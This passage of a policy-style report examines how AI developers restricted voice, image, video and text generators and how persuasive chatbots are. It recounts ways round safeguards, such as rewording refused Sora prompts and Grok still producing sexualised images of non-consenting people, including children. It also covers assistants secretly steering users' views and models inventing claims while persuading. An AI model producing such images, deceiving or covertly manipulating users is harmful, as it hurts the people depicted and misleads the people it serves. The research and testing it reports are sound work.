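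These results suggest that defenders mainly need many examples of a generator's writing, which a developer can supply without releasing the generator. OpenAI did this in May 2019 by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Samples are less useful against someone who alters the model, though. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that Grover then failed to detect most of the output. They could run this test because they had a model's weights. They still saw some value in Grover because it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one group of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

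In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers gives two further, stronger reasons. Propaganda has to stay closely on message, so using Grover to produce it would take a lot of human labour. And a well-funded adversary would probably train a larger model instead of downloading Grover. Both reasons suggest that the release added little danger, and neither depends on Grover being the best detector.

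Grover's release was more cautious than the argument for it. The team published the smaller versions at once, but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, and checked each applicant. More than 30 research teams got access this way. Zellers found the checks time-consuming and was uncomfortable that his own group had written the rules. The team dropped the checks on 17 September 2019. In notes that survive on Ecosyste.ms' *Grover* page, it explained that other large models had come out in the meantime, so a full release would do little harm.

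The full Grover was therefore public seven weeks before the full GPT-2. The two students at Brown built their replica of GPT-2 by modifying Grover's code, so software that Grover's developers had published to help defenders made it easier to get round OpenAI's restriction.

### Voice Engine

Voice cloning, unlike text generation, copies a particular person's voice, so developers can make that person's consent a condition of access. That condition would make little sense for a text model like GPT-2.

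OpenAI developed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. The model uses a text and a 15-second recording of a person to produce speech that closely resembles that person's voice, with no extra training for each new voice. It starts with random noise and gradually removes it until the sound matches how the person would probably read the text.

OpenAI restricted Voice Engine's ability to copy other people's voices but still used the model in its products. ChatGPT used it for spoken conversations from September 2023, and in November OpenAI added a service that reads text aloud for other companies' software. Both offered only preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors.

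A small group of partners began testing OpenAI's voice generator in late 2023, which OpenAI announced the following March in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). HeyGen used the generator to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, used it to offer more natural voices to users who cannot speak. Doctors at the health system Lifespan used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from the sound in a video she had recorded for a school project.

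OpenAI required its partners to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Partners could not let their users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. For any wider release, it recommended a check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would not imitate.

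OpenAI wanted the delay to give society time to prepare. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace the origin of recordings. It had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. But most of this work fell to others, and OpenAI could not make them do it. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), published that June, repeated the four aims without reporting progress on any of them. Neither post included test results like those for GPT-2, so outsiders could not judge how convincing the cloned voices were or how well the watermark worked.

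OpenAI widened access slowly. It limited its next audio model, GPT-4o, to preset voices as well, and The Decoder later observed that this model seemed to have replaced Voice Engine. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to "Custom Voices", but only for eligible customers, who had to contact OpenAI's sales staff.

That limit still applies in 2026. According to OpenAI's developer guide, copying a voice requires two recordings from the same person. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to a synthetic voice, and the request fails if the wording differs from the script. The second is the sample to copy, which can last up to 60 seconds. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. Any API customer can create a voice from a written description, but may not request an imitation of a named person.

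This consent rule is more thorough than the 2024 one, which depended on partners keeping their word. Someone with a recording of a politician's speech, for instance, would also need a recording of the politician reading OpenAI's sentence. A fraudster might try to fake that second recording with another company's voice generator, and the guide does not explain how well the system would detect this. But someone who already had a convincing clone would have little need for OpenAI's.

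### Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and the voice generators people could already use

Meta and Microsoft each announced a voice generator but did not release it. Meta's Voicebox, announced in June 2023, could match the style of a voice from two seconds of audio. Meta kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse, but it published a paper about the method and described a detector for Voicebox's output. Microsoft's VALL-E 2, presented in June 2024, could imitate a speaker from about three seconds of audio, and its developers reported that it matched human speech on two standard tests. They called it purely a research project and had no plans to make it a product. They also said that any use with real speakers should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

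Both companies were trying to prevent impersonation, but unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, neither set a date for reconsidering its decision or named partners who would make use of the delay. Although Microsoft had held back VALL-E 2, in 2025 it published VibeVoice, the speech generator that it soon partly withdrew.

Anyone who wanted to clone a voice during these years had other options. ElevenLabs began offering voice cloning to the public in January 2023 and acknowledged before the end of the month that people were misusing it. In November 2023, Coqui, a small company, published the weights of XTTS-v2, which can copy a voice from a six-second clip. Coqui shut down soon afterwards, but people could still download the model.

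In January 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its preview of Voice Engine, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. OpenAI cited this kind of election deception as a reason for caution that year, but the consultant had attempted it without Voice Engine.

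Fraud is harder to measure because official statistics often do not separate cloned voices from other methods. People in the United States reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total includes emails, text messages and callers who used their own voices. The losses do indicate how lucrative impersonation is, and a fraudster refused by OpenAI could turn to a cheaper service with weaker checks. Ending voice authentication at banks, one of the measures OpenAI called for, would protect customers whichever generator a criminal used.

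## How have image and video generators been restricted after release?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 and its voice generator from the public. Companies have more often released image and video generators publicly and added limits after people misused them.

### Stable Diffusion's removable filter

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The accompanying code included a safety filter that compared each image with a fixed list of sexual concepts and blacked out any close match. Users could turn the filter off with a small change to the code.

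Stability AI tried to build a limit into the model itself by filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the new version and kept using the old one, which they had already downloaded. Some fine-tuned the older models on pornography or on photographs of a particular person, then shared the altered versions.

Open image models also became a basis for "nudify" services, which turn a customer's photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An undressing app called DeepNude appeared in 2019, before Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of this trade would exist without that release. But the services let people who could never have set up the model themselves make these images, and Stability AI had no way to stop the services.

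### Sora 2's rules on real people

OpenAI kept its video generator, Sora 2, on its own computers and launched it on 30 September 2025 in an iPhone app that worked like a social network. Users typed a description, received a ten-second video with sound, and could post it to a public feed.

At first, people needed an invitation to use OpenAI's Sora app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the invitations as part of a gradual rollout, during which the company would learn how people used the model. OpenAI did not ask people why they wanted the app, so the invitations were not a form of vetted access. They also did little to limit the number of users. According to figures in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and a million within five days.

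OpenAI was stricter about who could appear in a video. Users could not generate a public figure from a written description or upload existing videos to alter, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs of people. The main exception was the "cameo" feature, later renamed "characters". People recorded their own face and voice in the app and chose which other users could put them in videos. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included them, including other users' unpublished drafts. Every video also carried a visible watermark at launch, along with hidden data about its origin.

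These rules did not cover historical figures, whom OpenAI had not treated as public figures, and users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. After his estate complained in October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of King and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same treatment. It also strengthened its safeguards that month after the actor Bryan Cranston objected to videos that copied his face and voice without his consent. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation, found many examples of Sora rules that were inadequate or that OpenAI developed only after harm had occurred. Users were also sharing prompts that got round the restrictions on sexual content.

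Later changes tightened some restrictions and loosened others. By March 2026, people with a character could turn on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. But OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, also announced that users could now make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI had only the uploader's word for this, whereas for a character it had a recording that the person had made for the purpose. The company applied tighter filters to videos made from photographs, and even tighter ones if the photograph showed a child. Its rules for cloned voices, by contrast, had become stricter, going from trusting its partners to requiring a recording of the speaker's consent.

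OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the last day for companies using the programming interface. OpenAI closed Sora for commercial reasons. Sora used a great deal of computing power when OpenAI was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the company wanted Sora's researchers to work on simulations for robotics. By January the app had fallen out of the top 100 on the US App Store.

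Closing the service ended new misuse of Sora 2, which Stability AI could never do for Stable Diffusion. Safety was not the reason for the closure, and Sora videos already in circulation remained. In comments collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, a critic named Gregory argued that within six months Sora had accustomed people to being unsure of what they saw online, whether it was casual comedy or footage of a war. On this view, the damage was done while the app was popular, and later restrictions could not undo it.

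### How often Sora 2 produced false news footage

OpenAI's rules on likeness did not prevent users from making videos of invented events. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes a test run two weeks after the launch by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. They left out claims about named public officials, which OpenAI's rules already covered.

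Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading out the falsehood. Others showed the supposed event, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots or immigration officers detaining a toddler. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. It refused the other four claims, including one that COVID-19 vaccines increase the risk of cancer, but the analysts could see no consistent reason for the refusals.

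Twenty claims are too few to give a precise rate, and the test does not measure marginal risk because the analysts did not try the same requests on other video generators. It does show that someone with no technical skill could get this kind of footage in minutes. People were also believing such videos by then. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos, all supposedly showing police pepper-spraying protesters, that drew millions of views with the watermark still visible. Anyone could remove the watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool.

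OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring. The company used thousands of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and its filters blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of the unsafe videos, depending on the category. They also let through at least 94.6% of harmless ones. The six categories included violence, self-harm, extremism and forbidden political persuasion, but none covered false news reports.

Such reports are hard to filter because nothing in the picture is forbidden. A presenter reading a false sentence looks the same as one reading a true sentence, so a filter would have to check the claim itself. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that classifiers (models that sort content into allowed and forbidden) cannot easily detect some deceptive content, and relied partly on watermarks and other marks of origin.

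Filters on depictions of particular people are easier to repair. On 10 October, NewsGuard's analysts got a video of a man resembling the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed from several accounts five and six days later. OpenAI may have fixed the filter by then.

### How many sexualised images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and users could ask it to alter anyone's photograph by replying to the post. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, where the people pictured could also see them.

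Interest grew rapidly on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported two estimates of how many were sexualised, one by their newspaper, the *New York Times*, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse.

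| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | One AI model found images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to all of Grok's images |
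| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A random sample of that size gives a reliable estimate of the overall share of sexualised images, if the software classified them correctly. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

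The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. It counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual, which would include a woman who asked Grok to put her in a bikini for fun. The Journal noted that the Center did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent, so 3 million is not a count of victims. A separate AI Forensics study, described by Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the end of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The three counts used different definitions and periods, but all of them suggest that sexualised pictures made up a very large part of Grok's output.

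Tools for making such pictures had existed for years, but Grok appears to have added more than a little marginal risk because it produced so many. Conger and colleagues compared its output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, because those videos were explicit and most of Grok's pictures were not. Grok was also free, needed only a sentence of instruction, and published its pictures directly to a large audience. An abuser using a downloaded model would have had to set it up and then find an audience.

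### Whether the limits on Grok worked

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on its platform to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also blocked the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

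Grok's public account then refused most requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Before January, Grok already tended to refuse full nudity, and users had requested images that stopped just short of it. Some now did the same with the new limit on bikinis. The block did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

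The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes tests that nine Reuters reporters ran after X announced the block. The reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person had not agreed. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Grok made more pictures after one reporter told it that a colleague had been abused as a child and was now crying over the ones it had made.

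A second round in late January succeeded in 29 of 43 cases, a lower rate, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. The reporters did not ask for nudity or sexual acts, so their tests did not measure how well Grok's limits on explicit images worked.

The Reuters reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all, so it was possible to block requests this blunt. Unlike someone who sends a sequence to a genomic model, the reporters had stated a harmful purpose in plain English. A more careful abuser would not mention consent, and the tests do not show how these three chatbots would respond to such a request.

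Blocking new requests also leaves older images online. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

### How regulators responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, and several countries temporarily or partly blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January. When X announced its block on revealing images, Ofcom welcomed it but kept the case open.

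Ofcom's powers have a gap similar to the one in X's own restrictions. The UK's Online Safety Act covers illegal material that people share on a social network, so Ofcom can investigate X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law does not cover that form of generation. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and later that month announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts.

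In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible penalties, including a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block the site. Nine months after the images appeared, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding.

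The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, which was also unresolved in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If these accounts are accurate, X had no assessment before the release to base a restriction on, and learned about the risk from the public.

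An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge the ban. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response and would rather the Commission enforced the rules it already had.

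### Which harms each limit can stop

Sora and Grok had several kinds of limit, and each is suited to a different harm.

| Kind of limit | Example | Harm it can reduce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | Sora's invitations | A sudden flood of misuse before the company understands it | Misuse by anyone with an invitation |
| By payment | Grok's image generation on X from 8 January | Casual abuse and the use of many throwaway accounts | Abuse by people willing to pay |
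| By subject depicted | Sora's ban on public figures and on people who have not opted in | Impersonation, and sexual images of identifiable people | False events that feature invented people |
| By type of output | Filters for nudity or violence | Explicit images, including images of people who do not exist | Humiliating or deceptive images with nothing explicit in them |
| By place of publication | The block on Grok's X account but not its app | Public humiliation and rapid spread | Images that users make in private and post elsewhere |

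Preventing sexualised images of real people requires restricting both who is shown and how they are shown. A company may be content to let users edit a friend's photograph and to let adults make erotic pictures of invented characters, but combining a real person with sexualised content causes harm. A filter that checks only for nudity will miss sexualised pictures of people in bikinis, and blocking only famous faces will not protect a classmate or a former partner.

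A list of protected names would not protect most of Grok's potential victims, because their names would never be on it. Sora's original rule protected private individuals better because it excluded all real people who had not opted in. It also blocked harmless uses, such as animating an old family photograph, and OpenAI partly relaxed it in March 2026 to allow them.

False news footage is harder to restrict in any of these ways. The presenter may be invented, the scene may contain no violence or nudity, and the user may have a paid account in their real name. Limits on users would help only if the company noticed and closed accounts that repeatedly made such videos. An OpenAI spokesperson told Rubinson and Chomnalez that the company acts on misuse it detects and can trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. Tracing a video helps after somebody reports it, but millions of people may have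 seen it by then.

### Whether charging for a feature counts as vetting

When X restricted image generation to paying users, it could argue that it knew more about them. A card payment usually leaves a name and a billing record, which could help the police identify someone who has broken the law. Payment also makes it more expensive to return after a ban. The number of images fell after 8 January, which suggests that the restriction discouraged many people, although growing public outcry may also explain part of the fall.

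Payment is a poor substitute for vetting. Carter and Butchello's scheme would ask users of the riskier biological tools to give a reason for using them, whereas X required only a paid subscription. Anyone willing to pay could keep using the feature, and the subscription income gave X some reason to keep it available.

Better checks on users would not have solved the problem either. A virologist may need a dangerous tool for a legitimate project, but hardly any project would justify digitally undressing a stranger without her consent. A man who wants such a picture of a colleague could pass checks on his identity, job and criminal record. To prevent this harm, the company needs to know whether the person in the picture has consented, which only that person can confirm.

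## How persuasive are AI models, and what makes them more so?

A chatbot, unlike a fabricated video, can change someone's mind through argument alone. Researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are in experiments with more than 100,000 people.

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, hold a written conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare the average final rating with that of a control group, whose members usually chatted about something unrelated. A ten-point effect means that opinions moved by a tenth of the scale on average, not that one person in ten changed sides.

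### Conversations about policies, candidates and causes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, using 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

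Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a voter can rate a candidate a few points higher and still vote for the other one. Participants in the experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature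 Asia, 2025).

How much a chatbot helps a campaign depends on how it compares with the people the campaign could hire instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in the same chat window, without telling participants which they were talking to. Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved them by 8.3 points on topics they had chosen and researched. The AI models moved them by about 13. The researchers then coached the debaters using their old transcripts and the replies the AI would have given, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

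The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies to close to the debaters' own. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can say in a short time, which also makes it cheap to use on many people.

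In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A test that measures only opinions would miss this effect on existing supporters, which might matter more to a campaign trying to get its supporters to vote.

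*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate harmful manipulation from fair argument, which the experiments described so far did not. It reports nine studies for Google DeepMind, which uses the same methods to test Gemini before release. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two funds. One version also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and another had instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

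In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. It often changed no more minds with the manipulative instructions than without them, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where it sometimes did worse than the cards when it had no manipulative instructions. These results support measuring efficacy and propensity separately. They also show a weakness in the efficacy measure, which counts every change of mind in the intended direction, including one that followed a sound argument.

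### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best evidence on what makes a model persuasive, because it varied several features separately. One was post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. The table gives each effect in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Feature | Comparison | Difference in persuasive effect |
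|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| General post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | With and without a second model choosing each reply | +2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, leading closed models | With and without a second model choosing each reply | +0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against a plain request to persuade | +2.3 |
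| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Density of claims | Each additional claim that someone could check | +0.3 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. For example, GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are thought to be much larger. A developer could therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive through an ordinary update, without building a bigger model.

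The researchers also trained models to persuade. They collected tens of thousands of conversations, recorded how far each participant's opinion had moved, and used this data to train a scoring model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. A simpler method, fine-tuning models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, made no significant difference to persuasiveness. The scoring method helped leading closed models much less than open-weight ones, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

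Changing a model's instructions was the easiest way to make it more persuasive. Out of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just asking the model to be persuasive. For getting petition signatures, however, the instruction to supply information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, and a prompt that let the model combine all the others was the most effective.

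Personalisation had a small effect in every version the researchers tried, including models trained on each participant's age, politics and stated reasons. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. This figure combines the benefit of personal data with the benefit of being a chatbot. The much larger 2025 study isolated the effect of personal data, so it is the better guide to what a campaign would gain by buying such data.

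The last row of the table is a correlation, unlike the others, because the researchers did not directly control how many claims a model made. But the changes to training and instructions that made models more persuasive usually also led them to make more claims per conversation. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were.

### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

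An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the old one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Lin and colleagues also found that models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

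The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made more false claims without persuading more people. Their results fit better with false claims being a by-product of having to produce many supporting facts, because a model may run short of true ones and make up the rest. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that a model became much less persuasive when researchers told it to use no factual claims.

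Participants in the 2026 experiments were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

If this account is right, a developer could make its model more truthful without losing much persuasive power. That would be worth doing, since listeners would at least be better informed. But a campaign could still use a truthful model to give only one side of an issue.

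### Small models and the case for restriction

The scoring method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model that people can use only through a company's service. The most persuasive model in the study was less than 3 points ahead. A propagandist who had a well-tuned small model but couldn't get the largest ones would therefore lose a few points of persuasive effect per conversation.

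The small Llama model matched GPT-4o only with GPT-4o's help. The scoring model that chose each of Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. It also needed 56,283 conversations with known results, which meant paying a great many participants. Open-weight models have improved since then and could probably do the scoring, but somebody would still have to collect the conversations.

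The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on these experiments, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them, together with the recorded changes of opinion, to train persuasive models. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar argument for controlling data on dangerous viruses, but the argument is weaker here because collecting opinions doesn't require a laboratory. A political consultancy or a social network that tests messages on its users could gather similar records in the course of business.

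The other methods are even harder to restrict. Anyone can tell a model to use facts and evidence, which raised persuasiveness about as much as the scoring method did. Limits based on computing power would also miss much of the ability, because a tenfold increase in computing power added little persuasiveness. This evidence weakens the case for withholding a model merely because it argues well, although a developer could still watch for abuse on its own service.

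### What happens outside a paid survey

Nearly all of these results come from people who were paid to read a chatbot's arguments. In ordinary life, they could close the window or never start the conversation. They might also hear the other side, whereas participants in a typical experiment hear only one persuader on each issue.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot in conditions closer to everyday use. They built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unaltered assistant and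 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero | 21 percentage points |

The covert version failed partly because the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to the covert version never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard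 deviations.

Users with the altered assistant also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that altered its assistant more strongly would presumably persuade users more, but also make them more suspicious.

The experiment probably overstated how persuasive chatbots are in some ways and understated it in others. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a chatbot would have more trouble changing minds about abortion or a presidential candidate. Participants were also still being paid for at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and told it to be discreet. A company could train its model to persuade, and could use it for years on people who had come to trust it.

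Velez and colleagues also cite figures showing that people rarely bring up politics on their own. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Because the total number of conversations is very large, these small shares may still represent many voters.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A lasting change in public opinion would therefore require repeated persuasion. But a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day, and later fading does not undo a petition signature or a donation.

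### Influence operations and the 2026 elections

AI companies' reports on the accounts they close show how propagandists use the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One created about 70 fake news sites, with a particular focus on the Democratic Republic of Congo, and more than 250 social media accounts to comment on their stories. Another, a commercial service, ran about a thousand fake accounts and profiled voters in every Malaysian constituency. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines for livestreams aimed at rural viewers.

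These operations mainly used AI to save labour in writing and translating articles, inventing journalists and producing the software that managed fake accounts. In the experiments, by contrast, AI argued patiently with one person at a time. At least one group came closer to this, using an AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran.

Producing more content did not guarantee an audience. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian operation had spread beyond its own accounts to real communities, or that the Bangladeshi videos had reached many people beyond the channels that carried them. Staff and contractors of Russian state media reached people more easily because their employers already had viewers, and at least one script written with Claude aired. OpenAI found in 2024 that AI had not meaningfully increased the audiences of covert operations, and this still seems broadly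 right for operations that start without an audience.

Propagandists who lack an audience can try to publish through outlets that already have one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets published it. Propagandists also combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes, so a single company usually sees only part of an operation.

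A company can catch only people who use its own service, so such reports would miss someone running an open-weight model. They also measure how far a message spread but rarely show whether anybody believed it.

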